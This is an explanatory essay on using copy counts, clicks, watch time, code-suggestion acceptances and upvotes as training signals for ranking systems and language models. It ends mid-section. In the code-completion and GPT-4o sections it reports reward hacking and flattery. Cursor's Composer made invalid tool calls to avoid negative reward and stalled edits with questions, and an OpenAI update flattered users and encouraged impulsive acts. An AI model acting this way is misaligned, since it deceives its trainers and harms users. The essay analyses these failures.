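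A crawl has too many documents to compare every signature with every other. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, a web dataset covering more than 1,000 languages, therefore compute 112 numbers per document and divide them into 14 groups of eight. Two documents match if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. For an overlap of s, the chance of that is:

chance of a match = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

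The chance that two documents are matched as duplicates is 5% at an overlap of 0.5, 56% at 0.7, 92% at 0.8 and almost 100% at 0.9. The runs here are five words long, so changing one word alters up to five runs. That removes all overlap between the library notices, but a 500-word page with one changed word has an overlap of 0.98 with the original.

Finally, the program groups near-identical documents into duplicate clusters and keeps one document from each. If A matches B and B matches C, all three go into the same cluster, even if A and C don't match directly.

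### Why curators removed the copies

Hugging Face, which built FineWeb2 and its English predecessor FineWeb, traces the duplicates to aggregators, mirror sites and templates, and sometimes to the crawler, when two links lead to the same page. Extra copies teach a model little. *CulturaX* (2023), a dataset in 167 languages, was deduplicated because earlier studies had linked duplicates to memorised passages and poorer generalisation. Copies can also put benchmark questions into the training text.

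Repeating a few documents can harm a model as well as waste computation. According to *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), an earlier experiment by Hernandez and colleagues found that repeating a small fraction of the training data made models worse at predicting new text, though the harm did not grow steadily with the number of repeats. But *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* reports that up to ten passes through heavily filtered data can beat one pass through a set ten times larger, given suitable changes to the training recipe. The results are compatible if the harm comes from repeating a small pool far more often than everything else.

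MinHash also misses some kinds of repetition. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that two pages with different articles can share a navigation bar and a copyright notice. Comparing whole documents will leave both pages in the dataset, including the shared text. Two pages can also make the same points in different words. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) argues that the more capable a model is, the more such pages affect its training like exact copies.

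### The most copied documents

A document being copied often doesn't show that it is good. In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) searched ten large training datasets for exact copies and found that the most copied documents were of poor quality.

| Dataset | Most copied text | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| OSCAR (web pages) | A notice that visitors must register before logging in | 1.8 million |
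| LAION-2B-en (image captions) | "Front Cover" | 1 million |
| RedPajama (mixed text) | A plant catalogue entry with "null" in place of the publication | 213,900 |
| The Pile (mixed text) | "n : 1", over and over | 3,800 |

Many of the duplicates that Elazar and colleagues found are automatic replies from websites that had blocked the crawler, so nobody copied these texts because they were good.

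But they are extreme cases. The Pile has 139 million documents with at least one exact copy, and these contain 64.6 million different texts, so each text appears about twice on average. Some of this duplication is deliberate, because the dataset's creators oversampled certain sources. In LAION-2B-en, the average is under four. The number of copies can still be a useful signal if a document found three or ten times is usually better than one found once.

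### Repeating documents that have copies

The case for counting copies grew out of a side effect of removing them. When a curator keeps only one copy of everything, a page that stayed online for ten years counts no more than one that appeared briefly. In their work on FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues argued that removing more than the largest clusters of duplicates could harm a model, because it raises the share of text that is unique but close to noise.

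Tang and colleagues kept the information differently in *TxT360*, an English dataset released in 2024. They removed duplicates across 99 Common Crawl snapshots (separate crawls of the web) at once, recorded the size of each cluster, and repeated the kept document according to that size. *K2-V2* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter model from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, used the same repetition weights. The last column below gives the combined share of its training mix from English web pages and question-and-answer text based on them. Code, papers and other sources made up the remaining 27%.

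| Copies found | Times repeated in training | Share of the training mix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 23.8% |
| 2–5 | 3 | 25.1% |
| 6–100 | 5 | 23.9% |
| 101–1,000 | 8 | 0.4% |
| Over 1,000 | 10 | 0.01% |

The weights rise far more slowly than the copy counts, so a text with 5,000 copies gets only about three times the weight of a text with two. The *K2-V2* team chose a few fixed weight levels because it considers duplication only an indirect sign of quality, and it set them by rule of thumb, with some small experiments.

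The team gives the largest clusters the highest weight, which is hard to justify from its own analysis. It found that small clusters often come from pages that their owners keep updating, such as a staff list edited over several years, while those of 1,000 or more mostly contain disclaimers and terms and conditions. The mistake has little effect, because such text is only about a billion of the 12 trillion training tokens.

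There is some evidence that higher-quality documents are more likely to have copies. *K2-V2* used a small model and a formatting score to pick out the best 22% of its web pages. Once repeats are divided out, about half of the text in that selection came from documents with more than one copy, compared with about a quarter in the other pages.

There is less evidence that the weights improve a model. According to Middle East AI News' *LLM360 project empowers pre-trainers with huge production ready dataset*, a version of TxT360 with repeats outperformed FineWeb on several measures. But TxT360 also includes 14 sources from outside Common Crawl, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

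### Setting the weights with a filter

Penedo and colleagues objected to the TxT360 weights for two reasons. Fixed thresholds don't transfer well between datasets, because smaller datasets have smaller clusters. The weights also favour the most copied documents, which the team found were generally of lower quality.

The team measured this with its quality filters, which reject pages by surface features such as average word length, repeated phrases and lines that end without punctuation. In French, the filters rejected both documents with no copies and the most copied 0.1% more often than average. They rejected documents in between less often, so a graph of the rejection rate against cluster size is U-shaped. The graphs for most of the other languages the team checked had the same shape, often shifted according to the size of the dataset.

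Penedo and colleagues turned these rates into weights, a step they call rehydration. The cluster size with the lowest rejection rate gets a weight of 10, and every size with a rate above the overall one gets 1. The rest fall in between. With a straight line between the two ends, the formula is:

weight = 1 + 9 × (overall rate − this size's rate) / (overall rate − lowest rate)

The example below uses invented numbers for 1,000 clusters, each represented by one document. The filters reject 600 documents, so the overall rejection rate is 60%.

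| Cluster size | Documents | Rejected | Kept | Weight | In the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 650 | 64% | 234 | 1 | 234 |
| 2–3 | 150 | 52% | 72 | 5 | 360 |
| 4–10 | 100 | 42% | 58 | 10 | 580 |
| 11–50 | 50 | 48% | 26 | 7 | 182 |
| Over 50 | 50 | 80% | 10 | 1 | 10 |

For clusters of 2–3, the weight is 1 + 9 × (60 − 52) / (60 − 42) = 5. Documents without copies make up 59% of what the filters keep but only 17% of the final training data. That is a large shift to base on differences of 10 or 20 points. The rule also doesn't account for how large the differences are. If the filters rejected 59% of one cluster size and 60% overall, that size would still get a weight of 10.

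Penedo and colleagues trained a separate model with 1.46 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens to test each step of their method. The scores below are averages over benchmarks in each language, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.

| Language | All text in the language | One copy kept | Filters added | Repeats added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 21.7 | 22.1 | 24.2 | 25.2 |
| Chinese | 20.3 | 20.9 | 22.5 | 24.3 |
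| French | 18.3 | 18.0 | 21.9 | 23.6 |
| Russian | 18.6 | 20.1 | 22.3 | 23.4 |
| Thai | 11.1 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Turkish | 18.2 | 19.3 | 20.7 | 22.1 |

Repeats raised the score in all six languages, by 1.0 to 1.8 points. If repeats made no difference, all six scores would rise by luck one time in 64. The average gain was 1.4 points, compared with only 0.5 from removing duplicates in the first place. The gains for individual languages are less certain. For example, more than a third of the French gain comes from a single reading test, on which the score rose from 29.3 to 35.0.

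The gains were also uneven across subjects. Reading comprehension rose by 2.3 points on average, but general knowledge rose by only 0.1 and fell in Russian. Every run had the same number of tokens, so repeating some documents meant training less on others. Rare facts may appear more often in documents without copies, though nobody has tested this directly. That would fit Badoni and colleagues' finding that less connected sites helped most with facts.

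In smaller languages, the model trains on every document more than once even without rehydration. The filtered Thai text, for example, has roughly 47 billion tokens, so a model would go through it about seven times. Rehydration changed which documents it saw most often.

### The filter as judge

Penedo and colleagues use the same filters to reject documents and to decide how much weight the remaining ones get, so any bias in the filters affects the dataset twice. Suppose the filters wrongly reject poems because many lines end without punctuation. If poems are common among documents with a certain number of copies, the rule will also lower the weight of the documents with that number of copies that passed the filters, including ordinary prose.

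The reasoning still holds if the filters are roughly right. A group with many bad pages probably has more bad pages that slipped through, so its remaining pages deserve less trust. Penedo and colleagues also trained models on documents from different ranges of cluster size, and report that the results closely matched the rejection rates. The benchmark gains in the table don't depend on the filters being right either.

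The scores don't show how much of the gain comes from the U shape, because they compare these weights only with no repeats. The TxT360 weights might have done as well, since both rules give documents with no copies a weight of 1 and documents with several copies a higher one. The two rules differ most on the largest clusters, which hold little text.

Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026) built *Fine PT-PT Web*, a dataset of European Portuguese, using weights that grow with cluster size. They cap the weights for very large clusters, which they take as a sign of spam or boilerplate.

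### What a copy count adds together

Many of these copies exist because a crawler saved the same page repeatedly, not because anyone copied it. When curators combine dozens of crawls, a page that the crawler visited 30 times can produce a cluster of 30, even if it exists on only one site. Vinagre and colleagues used data from the Portuguese Web Archive, which visits some news sites daily, and removing duplicates within each collection cut their data from 731 million documents to 148 million. The crawler's schedule inflates the count just as exposure inflates citations. Part of the count may also reflect link scores, since they help determine which pages Common Crawl visits.

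How long a document stays online is still informative, because somebody has to keep paying for the site and decide not to delete the page. *K2-V2* calls the number of years a document persists a simple but effective sign of quality. This is a different claim from saying that people copy good documents.

Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *xGen-small Technical Report*, describe how Salesforce separated these signals for two models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. For each document they recorded:

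- the number of times it occurred;
- the number of Common Crawl snapshots it appeared in, as a measure of longevity;
- the number of different domains it appeared on, as a measure of breadth.

They treated the number of occurrences as one quality signal among several, alongside text classifiers trained on high-quality sources. They upsampled documents separately for each signal and then merged the results, instead of combining the signals into a single score, so that no signal could dominate the mix. A document with few copies could therefore still get extra weight because a classifier rated it highly.

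Nijkamp and colleagues kept several variants from each cluster instead of one document, so that a repeated document could appear in slightly different wording. They also criticise a common practice of removing only some duplicates, because the remaining copies unintentionally give common documents more weight, which makes the effect of copying hard to measure. In their experiments, documents with more copies were often better, but the researchers give no figures and acknowledge that published evidence is limited.

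Another approach is to count how many curated datasets include a document. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) combined several existing datasets in each language and counted how many of them contained a near-duplicate of each document. A login notice with a million copies on the web counts at most once per dataset, and only if it passed that dataset's filters. The datasets are not fully independent, however, because many large public ones start from Common Crawl and apply similar filters.

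### Repetition and what a model considers popular

How often something appears in training text may also shape a model's judgement of how popular it is. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested this on two OLMo models, whose training text of 7.4 trillion tokens is public. They counted how often the text mentioned each of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products. They call this count pretraining exposure, though it doesn't measure how many people had a chance to see something.

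They then asked the models which of two names was more popular, three times per pair, and converted the answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. The table gives rank correlations with the number of mentions, averaged over the five types. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they have no relation.

| Names compared | Wikipedia page views | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
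|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 200 least mentioned of each type | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| 200 most mentioned of each type | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

The correlations in the first row overstate the relation because, for each type, Mozafari and colleagues took only the two extremes of a list of 5,000 names. A signal that separated the two halves of this sample but ordered the names within each half at random would score about 0.75. The other rows show a moderate relation among well-known names and a weak one among obscure ones.

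Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow mentions more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity. Their table doesn't show this, because it compares both page views and the models' judgements with mentions but never with each other. The models could have learned who is famous from what the text says about people, and famous people would be mentioned more often anyway. A direct test would train two models on the same documents, one with the repeated copies and one without, and compare their answers. If mentions drive the judgements, repeating a document ten times would make the people and products in it seem more popular to the model without adding evidence that they are.

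## Clicks and what they leave out

Search engines and video sites record every click, so they collect millions of small choices without asking anyone for judgments. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) explains why developers wanted to train on clicks. A model that ranks search results has to learn which results were relevant to which searches. Experts can judge relevance for web search, though this is expensive, but not for searches of someone's own email. They judge only the most promising documents, so the rest count as irrelevant by default. They also have to guess what the searcher meant, whereas the person who clicks knows what they were looking for.

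Clicks have another advantage over citations, stars and links, because a site that logs clicks also has a record of what it showed, to whom and in what order. A developer can use that record to estimate exposure and correct for it.

### Position bias

People are more likely to click results near the top of a list, even when better ones are further down, which is called position bias. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005, reprinted 2017), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked people's eye movements as they searched and compared their clicks with relevance judgements made by hand. They found that clicks are informative, but that a click alone is poor evidence that a page is relevant because it also depends on where the page appeared.

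Comparisons between results were more reliable. If someone skips the first two results and clicks the third, they probably prefer the third to both, which gives a developer two preference pairs. Preferences derived from clicks were reasonably accurate on average. *Evaluating the accuracy of implicit feedback from clicks and query reformulations* (2007), the longer version of the study, found that this was also true across the searches people make when they rephrase a question.

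But someone who clicks the first result has skipped nothing, so that click produces no pair. Every pair from a skipped result contradicts the order the site used, and a model trained only on such pairs tends to reverse that order.

### Dividing by the chance of being seen

Inverse propensity weighting uses the clicks themselves and corrects them for position. The propensity, as *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) defines it, is the probability that a user looks at a result in a given position. The method starts from the same product as the simple model of counts, with exposure now measured as a share of searchers:

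share who click = share who see the result × share who click once they see it

Dividing by the share who see the result gives the quantity the developer wants:

share who click once they see it = share who click / share who see the result

With invented numbers for one search:

| Position | People who see it | People who click it | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 14% | 14 / 70 = 20% |
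| Fifth | 10% | 5% | 5 / 10 = 50% |

The first result got almost three times as many clicks as the fifth, but the fifth's click rate among people who saw it was two and a half times as high.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel divide each individual click by the chance that a searcher sees a result in that position, so the method works even if nobody repeats a search. A click on the first result counts as 1/0.7, or 1.43, and a click on the fifth counts as 1/0.1, or 10. Suppose a result is exactly what a searcher wants. In fifth place they see it one time in ten and their click counts as 10, so the average is 1. In first place the average is also 1, because 0.7 × (1/0.7) = 1. Results that nobody clicked add nothing to the sum, which is convenient because nobody can tell from the log whether people disliked them or never saw them.

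The site still has to find out how often people look at each position. The team's method swaps the top result with a lower one in a small, random share of searches and compares the click rates. In the example, the result that 14% of people click in first place would get clicks from 2% in fifth place. That is a ratio of one to seven, the same as 10% to 70%. The site needs only the ratio, because multiplying every propensity by the same number doesn't change which result comes out ahead.

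In a week of such swaps among the top 21 positions on a working search engine for scientific articles, the lowest estimated propensity was about 12% of the top position's.

The swap also shows why raw clicks are risky in a ranking that updates itself. With the worse result first, 14% of people clicked it and 5% clicked the better one in fifth place. If the site had put the better result first, 35% would have clicked it and 2% would have clicked the worse one in fifth. The top result gets more clicks in either order, so a site that ranks by raw clicks will tend to keep whichever order it started with.

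### Where the correction works and where it fails

The method depends on three assumptions:

- Every relevant result has some chance of being seen. If the site never shows a page, there are no clicks to reweight. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) deals with this separate problem.
- The chance of being seen depends only on position. A result with a striking photo may catch the eye anywhere on the page, and the method would mistake that attention for relevance.
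- Position has no further effect on people who have seen the result. Some people click the top result because they trust the site to put the best one first.

Careless clicks do less harm, because the best ranking still scores highest, given enough data, as long as people are more likely to click a relevant result they see than an irrelevant one. In simulations, the corrected method kept its lead even when 59.8% of clicks were on irrelevant documents.

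The correction increases the variance of the estimates. Over 100 searches, the fifth result in the example gets about five clicks, and one more would raise its corrected rate from 50% to 60%, while one more click on the first result would raise its rate by only 1.4 points. The standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves an estimate, is about 22 points for the fifth result and 5 for the first. Reducing these to 2.2 and 0.5 points takes 10,000 searches.

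A common remedy is clipping, which sets a floor under the propensities. With a floor of 20%, each click on the fifth result counts as 5 instead of 10. That halves the standard error, but it also halves the corrected rate, to 25%.

Joachims and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations. They generated clicks from a Yahoo dataset whose documents people had rated, so the right answers were known. With few clicks, a model trained on raw clicks beat the corrected one. With more clicks, the raw model hardly improved, while the corrected model approached the performance of a model trained on all the human ratings. Overestimating small propensities did little damage, but underestimating them could be harmful.

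The team also tested the method on the live search engine, after training on 21 days of clicks. They mixed the results of two rankings into one list and recorded which ranking's results people clicked more. The corrected model beat the engine's hand-built ranking on 87 searches, lost on 48 and tied on 83. Against a model trained on raw clicks, it won on 95, lost on 60 and tied on 102. This is good evidence that the correction finds results people would rather click, but weaker evidence that those results were more useful, because the test picked the winner by clicks.

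No estimate of exposure can fix that last problem. Suppose one person clicks a result to check when a pharmacy closes, and another clicks a result in the same position about a drug's side effects and then asks a doctor to change the prescription. The method gives both clicks the same weight. In terms of the simple model, it recovers the chance of use but not the share of uses that matter.

### Counts that feed on themselves

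When a site shows usage counts, a popular item can become more popular because the site moves it up the list or because people choose it after seeing that others did. The music experiments by Salganik and colleagues help separate these two effects. In one experiment, songs appeared in a random grid, so no song had a better position on average, but visible counts still made downloads more unequal.

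Correcting for position would not have helped there, because the counts alone influenced people's choices. Even with a perfect log of every position, the site's operators could still have mistaken an early lead for quality.

Seeing the counts changed how downloads were spread among the songs, but it hardly changed how readily people downloaded what they heard. In the grid experiment, 30% of listens led to a download with counts visible and 29% without. In the experiment that listed songs by popularity, the figures were 40% and 39%.

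It is hard to say how much of the difference between the two experiments came from sorting by popularity, because the participants also differed. They were 74% female in the sorted experiment and 36% female in the grid experiment, probably because the team recruited them from different parts of the same website. Salganik and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. The team assigned people at random within each experiment, so comparisons within an experiment don't have this problem.

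Downloads were a fairly good measure of liking. Listeners were more likely to download songs with higher star ratings, with a correlation of 0.87 in the grid experiment. But participants had to listen to a song before they could download it, whereas on most websites people click first and find out afterwards what they have chosen.

### From views to watch time

According to Business Insider, YouTube's search and recommendation team, which Cristos Goodrow took over in early 2011, put video views above everything else and trained the recommendation system to maximise clicks. Views rose sharply, but people often moved quickly from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones. In August 2012, YouTube explained in *Why We Focus on Watch Time* that its features had rewarded videos that attracted clicks, even if viewers then abandoned them. YouTube had changed its suggested videos that March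 to favour the time people spent watching, and it announced the same change for search in October.

Suppose 1,000 people click a video and leave after 20 seconds on average, while 200 people click another and watch for five minutes. The first gets five times as many clicks but under 6 hours of total watch time, compared with nearly 17 hours for the second. Measuring watch time in effect weights each click by how long the person watched.

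Watch time is a crude weight, because a two-minute video on fixing a tap counts for less than a ten-minute video with the same advice. YouTube reported "less clicking, more watching" after the change to search, but any system that ranks by watch time should produce that result, whether or not viewers are happier. The company also had a commercial reason to prefer watch time, since it wanted to compete with television for people's time.

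YouTube later moved away from relying on watch time too. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that in 2016 the company changed its recommendations to "focus on satisfaction", which it measured using viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

### Engagement and what people say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked people whether they wanted what an engagement-based ranking showed them. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for two minutes. The team recruited 806 US adults in February 2023 who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking chose for each person, and the team also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

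Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. They said how each tweet made them feel, what emotions its author expressed, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan each one was and whether it was hostile to the other side. The team had registered its hypotheses in advance. The table shows how much the ranked tweets differed from the recent ones, in standard deviations.

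| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | not asked | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Overall, people liked the ranked tweets slightly better, so engagement was some guide to what they wanted. For political tweets, however, it was misleading, because the ranking chose angrier tweets, which people wanted less than the recent ones. Twitter's own randomised tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranking, so time spent did not reveal the problem.

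Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. The new selection was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. But almost all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets from the other political side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. So people's considered judgements are biased too, at least in politics. When the team broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply, and people did not see more tweets from their own side.

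The study is limited because half the tweets available for re-ranking had already been selected for engagement, and a real platform could choose from far more. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. Platforms rarely learn what people say they want because few users answer surveys, which is largely why engagement remains the usual target.

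### Accepted code suggestions

The same problem arises when language models complete code. As a programmer types, the editor suggests the next piece of code, and the programmer can accept it with a single key, dismiss it or keep typing. Each of these actions labels the suggestion without extra work. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), for example, trains models to decide when to show a suggestion. It counts accepted suggestions as positive examples and rejected or ignored ones as negative, although a programmer who ignores a suggestion may not have read it.

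Acceptance also depends on timing. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, built a filter that uses signals such as typing speed, but not the code itself, to decide whether to request a suggestion. Over four months of use, the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%, while the filter blocked 35% of requests. The filter probably can't explain the whole rise. If every request produces a suggestion and developers would have rejected all the blocked ones, blocking 35% of requests raises the rate only to 28.3%. Something else may have changed too, such as who was using the tool.

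Some programmers accept AI code suggestions much more often than others. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to go to people who had accepted more in the past. Training a model on acceptances without adjusting for this gives the least selective programmers the most influence over what counts as good code.

The company behind Cursor, an AI code editor, trains its suggestion model directly on these responses. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

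0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion therefore raises the model's expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and the gain was mostly in fewer interruptions.

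According to GitHub's *The road to better completions* (2025), the team behind its coding assistant, Copilot, originally optimised for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. A programmer will readily accept a closing bracket, but it saves very little work. The team therefore began to optimise for accepted and retained characters as well, meaning code that the programmer accepts and doesn't soon delete. During reinforcement learning, an early version of the model then wrote overly long completions with too many comments, so GitHub added rules that penalise unnecessary commentary.

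Counting the characters that users keep from a code completion is like measuring watch time for a video. It discounts suggestions that people accept and then delete, but it also favours longer suggestions, even though a one-line bug fix can matter more than fifty lines of boilerplate.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer, its agent for whole tasks, by turning users' responses into rewards. Cursor can release an updated model every five hours this way. The system originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no negative reward. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

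Part of the reward also came from the edits Composer made, and Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Editing rates would have fallen steeply if the team had not noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

Missing feedback caused both failures. In a search engine, a result's position affects whether it gets feedback, and the site can measure that effect. With Composer, the model's own behaviour decided which actions got feedback, so training could push it towards actions that got none. Even so, compared with a control group, 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in users' code and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

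Microsoft trained a newer Copilot model with rewards based on a language model's judgments instead of directly on user behaviour. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that filtering recorded edits by rules alone did not produce good training data. Some weak edits passed the rules, and some useful ones failed. The team therefore had a language model judge each candidate edit. A similar judge gives each response a reward of 1 or 0, and automatic checks can also fail a response, for example when the code no longer compiles.

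Acceptances and dismissals still shape this reward indirectly. The team compared the judge's verdicts with labels from users' recorded responses, then had an AI agent use samples of the agreements and disagreements to rewrite the judge's instructions. After 24 rounds, the judge wrongly failed 8.4% fewer suggestions and wrongly passed 1.1% fewer. These figures come from the same samples the agent used, so they probably overstate how well the judge would match new users' choices.

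For live tests, the team counts accepted, dismissed and ignored suggestions separately, and measures how many characters are retained after 30 seconds and after five minutes. It uses several measures because showing more suggestions can raise acceptances but also interrupt users more. The way the editor displays suggestions also affects the counts. Stopping ignored suggestions from reappearing cut dismissals per user by 22.4% with no change to the model, so training on raw dismissals would have penalised the model for the editor's behaviour.

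The final model and its editor settings cut dismissals by about 10% compared with the previous version, though the result was no longer statistically significant once the team corrected for multiple comparisons. The drop in dismissals suggests fewer interruptions, but programmers kept slightly fewer characters of the suggested code, a difference that could be chance.

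## Upvotes and thumbs-up as preference labels

People click on a search result or accept a code suggestion to get something done, whereas an upvote is a deliberate judgement. An upvote therefore seems closer to what a developer wants from a preference label. Developers have used votes both to choose training text and to build preference pairs.

The best-known early use was in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Radford, Wu and colleagues wanted web pages that people had already filtered, because checking a full crawl by hand would have cost too much. They turned to Reddit, a large site of discussion forums where users post links and vote them up or down. According to their paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, they collected every page whose link had received at least 3 karma, Reddit's word for points from votes. OpenAI put the dataset at 8 million pages.

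The GPT-2 paper calls Reddit karma a rough sign that other users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". These qualities aren't equally useful to a developer, and a vote doesn't record which one the voter saw. People can also vote after reading only the headline. GPT-2's success is weak evidence that filtering by votes helped, since OpenAI credited the diversity of the pages with giving the model examples of many tasks.

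### Preference labels from Stack Exchange

Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used votes as labels in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Comparisons made by paid annotators are expensive, so the team added a stage called preference model pretraining (a preference model is another name for a reward model). The model learned first from millions of pairs built from public data, then from a few thousand pairs made for the task.

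About 70% of the public pairs came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, the main one for programmers. The team gave each answer a score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked accepted the answer

Answers with a negative vote total got −1. From each question the team sampled two answers with different scores and labelled the higher one as better. Here is an invented pair, in which the first answer arrived within minutes and the second two days later:

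| | Upvotes | log₂(1 + upvotes) | Rounded | Accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer | 9 | 3.32 | 3 | No | 3 |
| Thorough answer | 5 | 2.58 | 3 | Yes | 4 |

The thorough answer wins only because the asker accepted it. Without that acceptance, the two answers would tie and produce no preference pair. If the asker had accepted the quick answer, which was the only one for the first two days, it would have won by the same margin.

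Because the score is logarithmic, each extra point takes about twice as many votes, so acceptance raises an answer's score about as much as doubling its upvotes. Rounding discards some pairs with close vote counts, but not consistently. Answers with 11 and 21 upvotes tie, while answers with 10 and 11 get different scores.

The score also doesn't adjust for exposure, as search engines can for position. Early answers therefore have an advantage, even over other answers to the same question.

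The other pairs came from Reddit comments, where the comment with more upvotes counted as better, and from Wikipedia edits, where the page counted as better after an editor had undone suspected vandalism. Askell and colleagues then fine-tuned their models on tasks such as judging summaries, picking plausible endings to a text and making ethical judgements. The extra stage clearly helped models above about a billion parameters when there were only 500 task-specific pairs, and it helped less with 5,000. The Wikipedia pairs, which involve no vote count, helped too, so the gain doesn't depend on votes in particular.

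Askell and colleagues got better results from the vote data when they replaced each ranking, "A is better than B", with two separate labels, that A is good and that B is bad. The separate labels gave about 5 points more accuracy than the ranked pairs after fine-tuning on 500 pairs, and 2 points more after fine-tuning on 5,000. They suspect that a model which has learned a detailed ranking from votes must partly unlearn it when the next task ranks things differently. Their results support training on votes before training on better labels, which is a much weaker role for votes than supplying the final reward.

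### Who votes

A small share of users cast most of the votes. *Cura* (He, Gordon and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,966,122 Reddit votes from users who had made their voting history public. Upvotes made up 74% of the votes. The most active 10% of users cast 86% of the votes, about 55 times as many per person as the other users. People who publish their votes may be unusual, but a developer who counts Reddit votes is mostly counting the opinions of the most active voters.

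The researchers wanted to help a community's leaders choose posts that fit their taste. The majority vote matched a chosen curator's vote only 65.9% of the time. A model that learned whose votes tended to agree with that curator's reached 82%. To stop heavy voters from dominating, they weighted each vote in training in inverse proportion to how many votes of that kind the person had cast. They also gave downvotes extra weight, since a model trained on mostly positive votes tends to predict upvotes for everything.

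The team re-ranked a forum for teenagers twice, first by the predicted votes of members who were also active in a feminist forum, then by those of members active in a men's rights forum. The two lists were strikingly different. The forum's ordinary vote count had hidden this difference by combining both groups' votes.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's account of the failure describes the role of user votes in unusual detail.

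The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a thumbs reward can make flattery score higher overall, even if the primary reward doesn't change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on the thumbs reward, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs make up 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.58. At 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. The two are equal at about 43%. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, and it describes its explanation as an early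 assessment. The thumbs reward is a likely cause of the update's flattery, but OpenAI doesn't report training a version without it.

The tests before release missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it. That user trial was not fully independent of the training, because OpenAI's trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down, among other things, and the model had been trained to earn thumbs-up.

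The release finished on Friday 25 April. On Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It then decided that behaviour problems such as sycophancy could block a release even when user trials look good. It also added sycophancy tests, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an early trial for volunteers.

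OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It did not say that it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Why thumbs-up reward the wrong things

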